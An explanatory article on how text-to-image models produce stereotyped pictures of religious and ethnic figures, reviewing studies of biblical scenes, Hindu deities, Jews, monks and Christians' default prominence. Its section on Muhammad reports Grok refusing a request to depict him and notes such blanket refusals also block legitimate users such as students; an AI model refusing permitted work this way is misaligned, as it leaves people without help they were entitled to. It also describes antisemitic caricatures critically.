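# Stereotyped depictions of religious and ethnic figures in text-to-image models: causes, measurement and attempts at correction

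## What is a stereotyped depiction, and how does a model draw one?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion brought these models to a wide public in 2022, and the chat assistants ChatGPT and Gemini now include them. When a prompt names a religious or ethnic figure (Moses, Jesus, a Jewish man) but doesn't describe the figure's appearance, the models tend to produce a narrow range of faces, clothes and symbols. Some of these come from long religious tradition, some come from pictures that are common on the web, and some are historical errors.

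The account of the finding of Moses in Exodus 2:5–9 describes nobody's skin, hair or dress, so an image model has to supply them. Pharaoh's daughter comes down to the Nile to bathe, notices a basket among the reeds, has a maid fetch it, and finds a crying boy whom she recognises as a Hebrew child. Van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah (2025), in *Mimesis, Poiesis, and Imagination*, made 417 Midjourney images of the scene, mostly using the plain text of English Bible translations as prompts. Almost every image had water, and most had a woman and a boy in a basket. The ethnicity and clothing of Pharaoh's daughter changed from image to image, Moses was sometimes a newborn and sometimes a toddler, and only some images had Egyptian buildings. Skin tones varied even where the prompt did not ask for it. Some images also contained men, although the women in the story find the baby by themselves. The variety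 the researchers report is an impression, because they judged the images by eye and did not count skin tones.

Human readers fill these gaps too. The ancient historian Josephus has swimmers fetch the basket, the medieval commentator Nachmanides puts the princess on the lowest step of a staircase into the river, and some Islamic traditions include seven daughters of Pharaoh. The Midjourney images rarely showed the seven daughters. Van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah had not expected them to, since few existing pictures show these versions.

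Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, attribute the general difficulty to words and pictures leaving out different things. A writer can mention a woman without giving her skin colour, but a realistic portrait has to show one. Linguists call a trait marked when the text names it and unmarked when writer and reader take it for granted. When a prompt leaves a trait unmarked, Hutchinson and colleagues expect a model to fall back on correlations in its training data. They list some ways around this, including a stick figure, a person seen from behind, a blurred background, or a set of varied pictures instead of one, but none of these helps someone who wants a single clear picture of Moses's face.

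### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model learns from an enormous collection of images, each paired with the text that accompanied it on a web page. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion such pairs, while Midjourney keeps its data secret. The text, known as the caption or alt-text, often identifies the subject of a picture without describing how it looks. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a portrait of Michelle Obama. A caption might give her full name, birth year and birthplace, while a description would mention that she is seated and looking at the viewer. If captions only name Moses, the model learns his beard and robe only as patterns in the pixels that tend to accompany his name.

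A text encoder first converts the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when the things they represent are similar. Many systems use the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. The embedding of "Moses" is therefore close to those of the kind of picture that people on the web have labelled "Moses". Closeness between a text embedding t and an image embedding i is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, t·i / (‖t‖‖i‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. Developers usually use a pretrained encoder without changing it, which is why *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first entry point for bias. Engineers also use CLIP to filter training data and score finished images, so the same association can enter more than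 once.

During training, developers add random noise to an image and have a neural network estimate that noise, given the caption's embedding. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise, estimates what to remove, removes part of it, and repeats. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, used 50 such steps for Qwen-Image and 28 for Stable Diffusion 3. A setting called guidance makes the image follow the prompt more closely, but usually reduces variety. Some recent models, including Stable Diffusion 3, learn to estimate the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself, but Smith and colleagues find the sources of bias identical in both designs. Most of these models also work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end. Smith and colleagues argue from the design that compression may discard details that are rare in the training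 data, such as particular skin tones or cultural objects, and that the decoder cannot restore them.

The starting noise depends on a number, the random seed. With the same settings, the same prompt and seed give the same picture, and a new seed gives a new one. Fernández de Caleya Vázquez and Garrido-Merchán (2024), in *A Taxonomy of the Biases of the Images*, write the whole model as a probability distribution, p(Y | X, θ), where Y is the image, X the prompt and θ the model's parameters. Training chooses the parameters that make a loss L as small as possible on the dataset D:

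θ* = arg min L(D, θ)

That expression has no term for historical accuracy or fairness. If D mostly depicts Moses one way, training rewards the model for reproducing that depiction.

Each picture is one draw from the distribution, so a single picture is weak evidence about the model. If a model gave Moses a white beard nine times in ten, ten pictures made with different seeds would still have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one without it. Dai and colleagues generated three images per prompt to distinguish a consistent tendency from chance.

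Some newer systems generate the image inside a language model. They divide the picture into small units, called tokens, and predict them one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. The request and the earlier conversation are part of the same sequence, and the randomness comes from choosing each token rather than from the initial noise. Qwen-Image still turns noise into an image, but its text encoder is a full vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts pictures.

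Improvements in how accurately models follow prompts have not removed their stereotyped defaults. Dai and colleagues tested four models on prompts that did not specify a stereotype-related trait. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images but also had the highest average stereotype score, 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. These figures do not measure how common stereotypes are in general, because the benchmark keeps only scenes in which Qwen-Image already tended to draw one. Only 67 of its 1,831 scenes concern religion, and most of the rest concern profession, race or gender.

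### Four things that look alike

A default depiction is what a model draws when the prompt leaves appearance unstated. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of a "person" were closest, by CLIP similarity, to its pictures of light-skinned Western men, and far from those of people from Africa, Asia and Latin America. A default becomes a stereotyped depiction when, over many images, it reduces a figure or a group to a few fixed traits. A hundred pictures of rabbis who all have the same black hat and the same beard are a stereotype, even though any one of them would be unremarkable.

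People who complain about such pictures may be objecting to any of three faults, or to something that isn't a fault.

Under-representation means that some people or things are missing from a model's images or appear too rarely. Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts that concerned religion without naming one, such as "a place of worship", and about 83% of the images were Christian. Each image of a church is fine on its own, but all other religions share the remaining 17%. Auditors dispute what the right share would be.

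A group can appear often and still be stereotyped, because stereotyping lies in how alike its members look. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, had six models produce photos, storyboards and comics. Christian characters came with a cross, Jewish characters with a kippah and Mormon characters with a white shirt and tie, and such associations persisted across formats. Clothing also marks national origin. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked two models for images of people of 206 nationalities doing everyday activities, and 28.4% of the images showed traditional dress, some of it impractical for the activity. That study did not test religion.

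Established iconography is the set of conventional signs by which a tradition identifies its figures. Hutchinson and colleagues group it with logos and hand gestures, which carry meaning without resembling what they stand for. A halo, for example, marks a figure as holy but does not represent a physical object. *Seeing The Words* (Makimei, Wang and van Peursen, 2025) examined more than 7,000 images made from five Bible passages and found halos and crosses in some of those by Stable Diffusion. These are conventional signs, so treating them as errors would misread them.

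Iconography also matters to believers. The Hindu participants in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) saw AI-generated religious images as more than artistic variations, and they objected when AI systems lost the variety and regional differences within their traditions. So a model can stereotype a deity even with correct iconography, if it draws one region's version every time.

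A historical error is a mismatch between an image and what scholars know of the time and place it depicts, so a single image is enough to show one. Given the Exodus passage, the older model DALL·E 2 produced one woman who looked Victorian and another who appeared to be Native American. Makimei and colleagues use famous paintings for comparison but warn that they are a poor standard of correctness. Nicolas Poussin's *The Finding of Moses* (1651), for example, makes a historical error by setting the scene in a European-looking landscape with Greek- and Roman-style buildings. The painting also dresses Moses's mother in blue, but this is iconography, since blue is the colour of the Virgin Mary.

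Generated images also mix these categories. For the expulsion of Adam and Eve, Midjourney repeatedly produced Western-looking people in a garden with trees and what were probably apples, often under an arch. The apple is a convention of European art (Genesis does not name the fruit). The Western faces exclude everyone else, and the repeated composition stereotypes the scene. Makimei and colleagues also call the clothing historically inaccurate, although it is hard to say what accurate clothing for Adam and Eve would be. More varied skin tones would address only the exclusion.

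Published taxonomies of bias in generated images divide the field along other lines. Fernández de Caleya Vázquez and Garrido-Merchán sort by the trait concerned, into four families:

- cultural: names, body type, facial features, hair, body accessories and modifications, religious belief, sexual orientation
- socioeconomic: education, income, occupation
- biological: disability, gender, age
- demographic: race, locality

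Their "religious belief bias" covers pictures that exaggerate a few practices or symbols into caricature. Their "naming bias" covers the looks a model attaches to a name alone. For example, it draws different women for "Laura" and "Rigoberta". A request for Moses falls under both categories and under race.

Smith and colleagues classify biases by what goes wrong. Representation bias means that some groups appear more than others, and stereotyping bias means that a group is shown with roles, clothes or settings nobody requested. In amplification bias, the images are more skewed than the training data. Composition bias means that people in a crowded scene appear in the roles a viewer would expect. In censorship bias, safety filters block or alter certain identities, and in fidelity bias, the images contain more mistakes for some groups. Neither scheme has a category for iconography or historical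 error, probably because most of this research concerns ordinary people in present-day scenes.

### Why religion is harder to draw than gender or skin tone

Skin tone is visible in a face, and observers usually infer gender from one. Porikli and Porikli could tell their labellers to judge gender by facial hair, jaw shape and shoulder width, but no such list exists for religion, and they note that religious identity is not always visible. A model asked to depict a believer therefore has to show the person's religion through something other than the face.

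Models mostly show religion through clothing and objects. Park and colleagues saw the same substitution for other traits that do not show in a face, such as headphones for autism. *MiSCHiEF* (2026), a set of test images about safety and culture, explicitly prompts for it. Its prompt for religious scenes asks for accurate sacred symbols, attire and artefacts, and requires everything else to be geographically neutral. This second requirement suggests how easily religion and place are confused.

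Ethnicity can also serve as a sign of belief. When Porikli and Porikli asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a photo of a religious person, labellers classed 30% of the people as Middle Eastern, compared with none when the prompt was for a Democrat, a Republican, a fascist or a communist. The "religious" people were also 96% male and 84% elderly. The percentages are rough because there were only a little over 50 images per topic, but the contrast is large.

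Dai and colleagues measured the difficulty more directly. For each scene they requested the stereotypical trait and then its opposite, and checked whether a vision-language model, acting as judge, could recognise both. For gender, both requests succeeded in 53% of cases with one judge and 44% with another. The figures were 20% and 15% for religion, and 35% and 27% for the larger of two groups of race scenes. A low figure could mean that the model failed to draw the sign of a trait, that the judge failed to see it, or that the default was so strong that the opposite request had no effect.

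The more recognizable a person's religion is in a picture, the closer the picture is likely to be to the stereotype, which makes it harder to produce less stereotyped pictures. A picture of a Jewish man in an ordinary jacket, without a kippah, may be perfectly good, but a judge who sees only the image cannot tell whether the model followed the request.

Ethnicity raises a related problem, because a generated person has an appearance but no ancestors or identity. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) write in *Stable Bias* that these fictive humans have "no inherent gender or ethnicity". An audit can therefore record only perceived ethnicity, the category that an observer or a classifier assigns from looks. Porikli and Porikli used White, Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern and Other, in line with US Census Bureau definitions, but a labeller in another country might well divide the same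 faces differently. Religious pictures make the judgement harder because the observer also sees the robe and the headscarf, and a label of "Middle Eastern" may owe as much to the headscarf as to the face.

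## How do the models draw biblical and other sacred figures?

The Gospels don't describe Jesus's face, hair or skin, but most people in Western countries would immediately recognize him in a picture of a slim, pale man with long wavy brown hair, a beard and a robe.

### Where the familiar face comes from

The earliest surviving pictures of Jesus date from the third century, and many show a young man with short hair and no beard. Pictures of him with a beard and long hair spread from the fourth century, and art historians often connect them with images of older gods such as Zeus. The art historian Brenda Sanderson told CNN, for a 2024 article about AI pictures of Jesus, that Greek and Roman artists had made their gods look strong and healthy long before Christianity. European painters later gave Jesus the skin colour of the people around them, and missionaries and printers took these pictures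 to other continents.

The best-known modern picture of a white Jesus is *Head of Christ*, which the Chicago commercial artist Warner Sallman painted in 1940. Publishers printed it on calendars, church bulletins and wallet cards, with an estimated total of more than 500 million copies. In *From Verse to Vision*, Chrostowski and Najda (2025) name Sallman among the artists who popularised the white Jesus that now appears in AI images, though they wrongly place him in the nineteenth century. They don't count his pictures in any training data, so the link between this portrait and the models is a plausible guess.

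Other Christian traditions depict biblical figures differently. Ethiopian church painters usually give Jesus and Mary brown skin and large dark eyes, and Mexico's Our Lady of Guadalupe is a brown-skinned Mary. In the twentieth century, artists in China and Korea dressed Gospel characters in local clothes. These pictures are no more historically accurate than Sallman's, but a model that always returns the European type leaves them out.

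Historians can say more about how Judeans generally looked than about how Jesus did. From skeletons and surviving portraits from Roman Egypt, they infer that a typical Judean man of the first century had dark hair, brown eyes and olive-brown skin. He probably wore his hair fairly short, since Paul, writing a few decades after Jesus's death, calls long hair a disgrace for a man (1 Corinthians 11:14). In Matthew's Gospel, Judas has to identify Jesus to the arresting party with a kiss, which suggests that Jesus didn't stand out. This evidence doesn't show what Jesus's face looked like, and neither does a forensic reconstruction from another person's first-century skull. There is even less evidence about Moses, and scholars disagree about whether he existed. An auditor can therefore call a blond Jesus improbable, but can't compare the other pictures with a known likeness.

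### Seven thousand images and a European yardstick

Makimei and colleagues used paintings as their standard instead. In June 2023 they built the Visio Divina Dataset, which contains 7,116 images from nine generators: 616 from Midjourney, 500 from DALL·E 2 and 6,000 from seven versions of Stable Diffusion. The largest earlier collection they knew of had 1,128 images and no record of the prompts.

The researchers used five passages of Bible text as prompts, on the expulsion from Eden, the Tower of Babel, the binding of Isaac, the Last Supper and the finding of Moses, and added no instructions about style or content. The passages on Babel and the Last Supper were too long for DALL·E 2, so for that model the researchers removed the punctuation and the most common words.

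For each passage they chose five paintings, nearly all from the Renaissance and Baroque periods, because painters of those times worked in a naturalistic style. Software then counted the people in every picture, estimated their gender and age, and rated the mood from negative to positive. The researchers rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, took the difference between the generated images and the paintings, and averaged the differences. In simplified form, the distance of a generator from the paintings is

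D = (1/K) Σ |gₖ − pₖ|

where K is the number of measures, gₖ is the generator's value on measure k and pₖ is the value for the paintings. In the researchers' own example, a set of generated images has 5.4 people on average and the most crowded image has 16, which gives 5.4/16 = 0.34. If the paintings score 0.43, the difference for this measure is 0.09.

Midjourney came closest to the paintings, with an overall distance of 0.128. The Stable Diffusion versions scored between 0.145 and 0.156, and DALL·E 2 was furthest from them, at 0.179. Nearly half of the gap between Midjourney and DALL·E 2 comes from the Last Supper, for which DALL·E 2 mainly produced unreadable lettering. The software detected no people in over 90% of its Last Supper images. The prompt for this scene was one of the passages with words missing, which may explain part of the failure.

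The score does not measure skin colour, facial features, clothing or religious symbols. If two generators drew the Last Supper with the same number of men, of the same ages and in the same light, they would get the same score even if one made Jesus blond and the other made him dark. Images score higher the more closely they resemble European painting, but only in the features that the software can count.

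The comparison is also partly circular, as Makimei and colleagues acknowledge. Leonardo's *Last Supper* and Bruegel's *Tower of Babel* are among the most reproduced pictures in the world, so they have probably influenced the models as well as the standard used to judge them. Some of Stable Diffusion's images of Babel were close to copies of Bruegel's painting. The researchers suggest that Renaissance art in Midjourney's training data may help explain its good result. If so, the score partly measures how much of that art the model learned.

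Makimei and colleagues' most direct finding on ethnicity is that Midjourney's Adam and Eve looked Western. They noticed this while going through the images by hand and gave no count. Their automatic score could not have detected it because it did not measure faces. Even if it had, a European couple would still have scored as normal, because the score compared the images with European paintings.

The gender software sometimes mistook men in biblical dress for women. In one Midjourney picture of the Last Supper, it labelled three men as women, including the central figure, who is presumably Jesus. Makimei and colleagues blame the long hair, robes and head coverings, which the software had probably learned to associate with women. The same problem seems to affect the paintings used for comparison. For the five paintings of the Last Supper, the researchers' counts average 7.6 men and 2 women,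 although the scene traditionally has thirteen men and no women. A generator could therefore come closer to the paintings' counts by drawing more people whom the software mistakes for women.

Some errors are easier to establish because they don't depend on knowing what a figure looked like. One Stable Diffusion version put a cross on the wall behind the Last Supper, which takes place before the crucifixion, and another in the scene of Abraham and Isaac, set many centuries earlier. Both crosses are historically wrong, though the second would make some sense as iconography, because Christians have long read the binding of Isaac as a foreshadowing of Jesus's death, and a painter might add a cross to make that point. But the model may simply have learned to associate crosses with biblical scenes.

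Makimei and colleagues, who give the King James Bible as their source, wonder whether its archaic English encouraged the crosses and halos. But the Babel prompt they print matches the wording of the Revised Standard Version, a twentieth-century translation, so old-fashioned language is a weaker explanation. Words such as "cherubim" and "the Lord God" would have religious associations in any translation.

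### Why the Moses pictures looked more varied

The 417 Midjourney images of the finding of Moses seem to show the opposite, since van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah saw a range of skin tones that they had not always asked for. They also compared the images with the first pictures from a Google search for the same scene, many of which followed European religious painting, and judged Midjourney's to be more diverse.

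Their evidence is hard to check. They published only 50 of the 417 images, which they chose themselves to give a "balanced and meaningful presentation" of different styles and translations. Because they selected for variety, nobody can use these images to estimate how often Midjourney drew a dark-skinned princess. None of the three pictures they print to illustrate the range of skin tones was made from plain Bible text at ordinary settings. One came from a prompt for Catholic saint art, another from a run with Midjourney's "weirdness" control at 3000, which pushes the model towards unusual pictures, and the third from a list of the scene's visual elements.

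The variety may still be real, perhaps partly because a model has less of a template for Pharaoh's daughter. Exodus doesn't name her, and no portrait of her is as famous as Sallman's Jesus. Outsiders also can't rule out that Midjourney adds a hidden instruction to vary the people it draws, like those that changed historical figures in other systems.

Varied skin tones don't make the scene accurate, because a picture can avoid the European default and still use another stereotype. In some images, the Egyptian princess wore bright colours and so many jewels that van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah compared her to figures in Orientalist or fantasy art.

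### What a more detailed prompt changes

A user who dislikes the default can ask for something more specific. Chrostowski and Najda, who work on Catholic religious education, tried this in June 2025 by asking ChatGPT for two scenes from Matthew's Gospel, the baptism of Jesus and the Last Supper. For each scene, one prompt gave only the event and the Bible reference, while the other also asked for Catholic symbolism and said the image was for religious education. They kept the first picture each time, so the study consists of four images. They identify the generator as DALL·E 3, but the pictures may have come from GPT-4o's own image generation, which OpenAI had by then made the default in ChatGPT.

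The short baptism prompt produced Jesus, John the Baptist, water and a dove. Jesus had no halo, and nothing in the picture suggested the voice from heaven that Matthew describes. The longer prompt added a lamb, the Chi-Rho (a symbol made from the first two Greek letters of "Christ") and the Latin words "Ecce Agnus Dei" ("Behold the Lamb of God"). Chrostowski and Najda call the inscription the most serious error, because the Baptist says these words in the Gospel of John, not in Matthew's account of the baptism. But Christian painters often gave him a scroll with the same phrase, so the model may have been following an old convention. In both pictures Jesus had European features.

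The Last Supper prompts gave similar results. The short prompt produced a soft, nineteenth-century-looking scene arranged like Leonardo's painting, with fewer than twelve apostles. The longer prompt added a halo, a communion wafer and a golden chalice to a European-looking Jesus, and a cross above him. Chrostowski and Najda object that the wafer and chalice belong to later church ritual and that nothing in the image refers to Passover, the Jewish festival during which the meal takes place in Matthew's Gospel.

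They had asked for Catholic symbolism, though, and the model supplied it. Neither version of the prompt specified a first-century Jewish setting or anyone's appearance. With only one image per prompt, the comparison tentatively suggests that asking for more symbols adds symbols without changing the face. It doesn't show whether asking for a Judean man with short dark hair would have worked.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect the figure's body. CNN's article described the AI pictures of Jesus then circulating on Facebook, many of them rugged and handsome, some with tattoos or bulging biceps. Christopher Framer, a programmer, told CNN that adding a word such as "strong" or "fighting" can change the result considerably. The Facebook pictures are therefore weak evidence of the models' defaults, since nobody knows what the users typed or how many images they threw away. People who post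 for likes also have a reason to choose the most striking image.

Adding detail to a prompt sometimes doesn't help. In *Why Doesn't AI Want to Show Me Jesus*, the writer Freddie deBoer tried to get a picture of Jesus washing someone's feet, as he does for his disciples in John's Gospel. Dozens of prompt variations on several generators, including DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1, failed to produce one. Many of the pictures showed someone else washing Jesus's feet. deBoer suspected a bias against the scene he wanted. A more mundane possibility is that image models of that period often confused who was doing what to whom. Luke's Gospel also has a woman washing Jesus's feet, a popular subject for painters, so the training data probably included many pictures of the reversed scene. His test was informal and can't separate these causes.

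### Can a model leave religion out and still stereotype it?

Citing earlier research, Chrostowski and Najda also write that DALL·E consistently omits explicit religious references, even when a prompt mentions a biblical figure. This seems to contradict the complaint about crosses and halos. The term for this omission in that research is exnomination, the French theorist Roland Barthes's word for the way a dominant group comes to seem so normal that nobody needs to name it.

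The experiment behind this claim was narrower than the researchers' summary of it. In August 2022 they tested DALL·E mini, a small open version of the model, with 60 prompts that joined an adjective such as "devout", "holy" or "spiritual" to a noun such as "boy" or "people". They avoided words that belong to one religion, so no prompt mentioned a biblical figure. They generated ten images for each prompt. Three of the researchers independently labelled every batch, marking the religion as indistinct unless they could clearly recognise it.

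The results varied greatly with the adjective and also depended on the noun. About 93% of the "devout" images and 81% of the "pious" ones showed no recognisable religion, and many looked like pop groups or members of student clubs. The researchers suspected that these words were rare in the training captions and that the model had produced "devoted" fans instead. For "holy", 73% of the images were recognisably Christian, but "holy man" produced only Hindu figures and "holy people" mostly Muslim ones. The "spiritual" images were 41% Buddhist, and many showed a neon figure in the lotus position, which the researchers thought was closer to a Western caricature than to anyone's religious practice.

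They had predicted that Christianity would be the most common recognisable religion, and it was for three of the five adjectives. The "indistinct" images are harder to interpret. A devout boy in a T-shirt could be an example of Barthes's unnamed norm, a Christian drawn without a cross because Christianity is the default. He could also show that the model had not learned a useful meaning for "devout". The pop groups make the second reading more likely for "devout".

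Models can both omit religious imagery and stereotype it, partly because different prompts produce each result. A word like "devout" gave DALL·E mini little to draw, while a Bible passage points to centuries of religious art. DALL·E 2, the larger and later model, added halos, angel wings and church-style glass to some of the Eden and Isaac scenes in the Visio Divina Dataset, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that DALL·E leaves religion out. Porikli and Porikli found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended towards stereotype instead, with most of its images for religious prompts being Christian even without a named religion.

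They can also occur in the same picture. The ChatGPT baptism from the short prompt left out the halo, a religious sign, but kept the conventional European face for Jesus. Whether the missing halo is a loss depends on the picture's purpose. A Catholic teacher may want a halo, while someone who wants to know what a bystander at the Jordan might have seen is better off without one. The European face is also a poor choice for showing the bystander's view, though the teacher could treat it as an optional convention.

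### Hindu deities

These tests date from 2022 to 2025, and the models have changed a lot since. Searches up to December 2026 found no systematic audit of how current models depict Jesus, Mary, Moses, the Buddha or the Hindu deities. Recent evidence consists of interviews and individual incidents, which can show that something happens but not how often.

*Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* reports interviews with 15 Bangladeshi Hindus, conducted between June 2024 and April 2026. One of them, a 29-year-old man, had seen an AI picture of the god Rama with very white skin. He objected that scripture describes Rama as dark and said the pale version imposed a foreign standard of beauty. This case differs from that of Jesus because the believer can cite a description in his tradition's own texts to dispute the picture.

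The same man complained about Hanuman, the monkey-like god who serves Rama in the epic *Ramayana*. In the stories the man grew up with, Hanuman is wise, devoted and compassionate as well as strong, but the AI pictures he saw almost always showed Hanuman as angry or ready to fight. An audit that recorded only skin tone and clothing would miss this stereotype, because it concerns Hanuman's character more than his looks.

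Both examples come from one participant, who didn't say which models made the pictures or what the prompts were. Other participants objected above all to sexualised images of goddesses, whom Hindus often address as mother. Another man worried that the constant flow of images of human-like gods hides the Hindu idea of an ultimate reality without form. Better drawing could not fix that, because any picture of a deity gives it a form.

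The man who disliked the pale Rama also described a benefit. He explained that some worshippers meditate on a clear mental picture of their chosen deity, and that scripture leaves room for each person to imagine it. Few people can paint, and he had seen others use AI to make serene images close to what they had in mind. A devotee can use a model this way only if it will depart from its default depiction when asked.

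### Refusals to draw Muhammad

The dispute over Muhammad is about whether a system should depict him at all. Many Muslims today regard any image of him as forbidden, yet Muslim artists in Persia and the Ottoman Empire painted him for centuries, sometimes with a veil over his face. *Images of the Prophet Muhammad*, from the art history site Smarthistory, stresses that no single view represents all Muslims, past or present.

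In February 2026 the American political commentator Laura Loomer asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, for an image of Muhammad. According to Al Bawaba's *Laura Loomer asks Grok to generate AI image of Prophet Muhammad* (2026), she then posted that Grok had refused and gave adherence to Islam as its reason. This is one user's account of one request. Even if she quoted Grok correctly, a chatbot's explanation for a refusal is itself generated text and may not describe the filter or instruction that blocked the picture.

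Refusing to draw Muhammad prevents stereotyped images of him, but it also applies one position within Islam to every user, including a student who wants to discuss how Persian painters depicted Muhammad. Developers could refuse only requests that seem meant to insult, but the system would then have to guess a user's motive from a short prompt.

They also have to decide whose standards of offence to apply. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of safety judgements about image prompts, has a language model rate the same kinds of harm from different points of view. In one, the model is told that it has no particular cultural background, and in another it is told to judge as an anthropologist of the Middle East who knows which acts of blasphemy and desecration have provoked violence. The model could easily rate a request for Muhammad's face as harmless from the first point of view and dangerous from the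 second.

Requests to edit a picture can also require a religious judgement. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Chatbot Stated Jesus Did Not Qualify as a Fake God* (2026) reports that in October 2026 someone asked Grok to remove the "fake gods" from an image, and it left Jesus in. Grok cited historical sources and Christian claims to justify the choice, but said it had no religious beliefs of its own. Historical evidence that Jesus lived can't settle whether he was divine, so it gave Grok no neutral way to carry out the request. Grok could have asked the user which figures to remove.

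## How do they draw members of religious and ethnic groups?

Anyone can compare a picture of a Sikh or a Jewish woman with living people, unlike a picture of Moses, whose appearance is unknown. Studies made between 2022 and 2026 describe three recurring patterns. A model may draw everyone in a group with the same marker, such as a turban. It may draw one subgroup, such as Orthodox Jewish men, whenever the prompt names the larger group. It may also associate a group with threat, poverty or money. One picture can combine all three patterns. The evidence varies a lot in quality, and some of the best-known examples rest on very few images.

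### Eight belief systems in one model

*Cultural Biases in Generative AI* (Maggi, Mautner Markhof and colleagues, 2022) compares the most groups and is one of the oldest such studies. In late 2022, the team gave Stable Diffusion 2 the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by a word for a follower of each belief system. They made 50 images per prompt and examined a random 20.

| Group | Appearance in the images |
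|---|---|
| Buddhists | Mostly statues; the human figures looked like East Asian monks |
| Christians | No religious sign; Black, white and mixed-race people |
| Hindus | Indian; all with a bindi (a mark on the forehead) or forehead jewellery |
| Jews | White men in what looked like early twentieth-century portrait photographs; no hats or sidelocks |
| Muslims | Middle Eastern; large beards on men, headscarves on women |
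| Sikhs | Indian; all in turbans |
| Shintoists | Japanese; a few in traditional clothing |
| Atheists | White men, mostly middle-aged with long brown hair, many of them smiling |

Only the images of Muslims and Hindus included women. Some of the men wore headscarves or forehead marks that women of their faith usually wear. The images of atheists reminded the researchers of Jesus.

Twenty images is a small sample. Even if all 20 images of Sikhs show a turban, the true share could be as low as about 86% at the usual 95% confidence level. The Buddhist result is weaker still. Statues made up 85% of those images, presumably 17 of the 20, so the remark about monks would rest on three images.

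Maggi and colleagues write that Christians and atheists, the two groups most associated with the West, were shown with no outward sign or fixed ethnicity, which they call exnomination. Their own descriptions fit this only loosely, because the atheists were all white and the Jews also had no religious dress.

### The same signs in photos and comics

Images from current models also contain religious signs. Park and colleagues found the crosses, the kippahs and the Mormon white shirt and tie in an August 2026 study that tested two OpenAI models (GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2), two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini 3 Pro Image) and two older open models (FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL). They took 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, from a benchmark for written stories. Twenty prompts concerned religion, and the rest covered six other topics, such as age and disability.

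Each prompt introduces two people without saying which of them has a certain trait or did a certain thing. The models drew each situation as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. This produced about 2,400 images, of which roughly 340 should concern religion.

The researchers then judged whether each image settled the open question in line with the stereotype. For the four commercial models, about 26% of photos did, compared with 36% of storyboards and 44% of comics. Speech bubbles and captions in a comic can state outright what is only implied in a photo. The open models seemed much less biased, with 93.6% of their images neutral, mainly because they followed the prompts badly. For example, they answered some Korean prompts with unrelated pictures of food.

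These percentages combine all seven topics, so they don't show the rate for religion alone. Park and colleagues found the crosses and kippahs in all three formats and describe them as recurring, but didn't count them.

Their set-up probably encourages such signs. If a picture has to contain a Christian and a Buddhist, a cross is an obvious way to show the viewer which is which. Requesting one Christian alone would better test how a model draws Christians by default. The Mormon outfit is harder to excuse, because it uses the clothes of young missionaries, a small subgroup, to represent the whole church.

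### Buddhists and Christians

*Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) used larger samples, asking three models for a "monk" and recording the race and gender of each figure. All 50 of Stable Diffusion's monks were Asian men, as were 35 of DALL·E 3's 36. Of Adobe Firefly's 52 monks, only 5 were Asian and 24 were women.

The DALL·E 3 figure is less reliable than a sample of 36 monks would suggest. To save time, the researchers had the model draw people in grids of nine, so the 36 monks may come from only four requests.

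They then asked for a "monk who is black". Stable Diffusion still drew 50 Asian monks and no Black ones. DALL·E 3 drew 3 Black monks out of 53, and Firefly drew 26 out of 52. The request is realistic, since Ethiopia has had Christian monasteries for well over a thousand years. The first two models apparently associated "monk" with Asian men so strongly that an explicit instruction had little effect. Firefly avoided that stereotype but probably overcorrected, because a large share of the world's monks are Asian Buddhists.

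Text-to-image models tend to depict Christianity when the prompt names no religion. The clearest figure comes from a June 2025 study by Porikli and Porikli, which reported an 83% Christian share for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022. The study covered 160 topics and over 16,000 generated images, but the religion result is a small part of it. The table has only two columns, "Christianity" and "Other", so it doesn't show whether the remaining 17% included any mosques or Hindu temples. The study also tested a newer model, Flux-1, and collected 8,000 pictures from Google's image search, but it tabulates no religion figures for either.

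For the prompt "a religious person", Flux-1 drew only elderly men, 80% of them white and 20% Middle Eastern. Its images were less varied than those of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, which showed 66% white and 30% Middle Eastern people. But nearly all the Flux-1 percentages for such prompts are multiples of five, which suggests that the labellers counted about 20 images. If so, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be chance.

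### Jews

Maggi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2 produced old-fashioned portraits of Jews. Adding "young" or "modern" to the prompt hardly changed them, and most stayed black and white. The researchers suspected that the training data contained mainly historical photographs of Jews, but did not check.

By 2024, image models usually drew Jewish people as old men in black hats. *Microsoft's Copilot image tool generates ugly Jewish stereotypes*, a Tom's Hardware article from that year, describes one journalist's tests over several months. For the prompt "jewish boss", Microsoft's Copilot Designer almost always drew cartoonish religious Jews among Stars of David and menorahs, sometimes with bagels or piles of money. One picture showed a kind of demon with pointed ears and a black hat, holding bananas. Midjourney also drew Jewish bosses as old men in black hats, but did not caricature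 them.

The pictures use Jews who wear black hats to represent all Jews. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey cited in the article, only 9% of American Jews identified as Orthodox, and many Orthodox Jews don't wear black hats. The pictures also leave out most Jewish women and Jews who aren't white.

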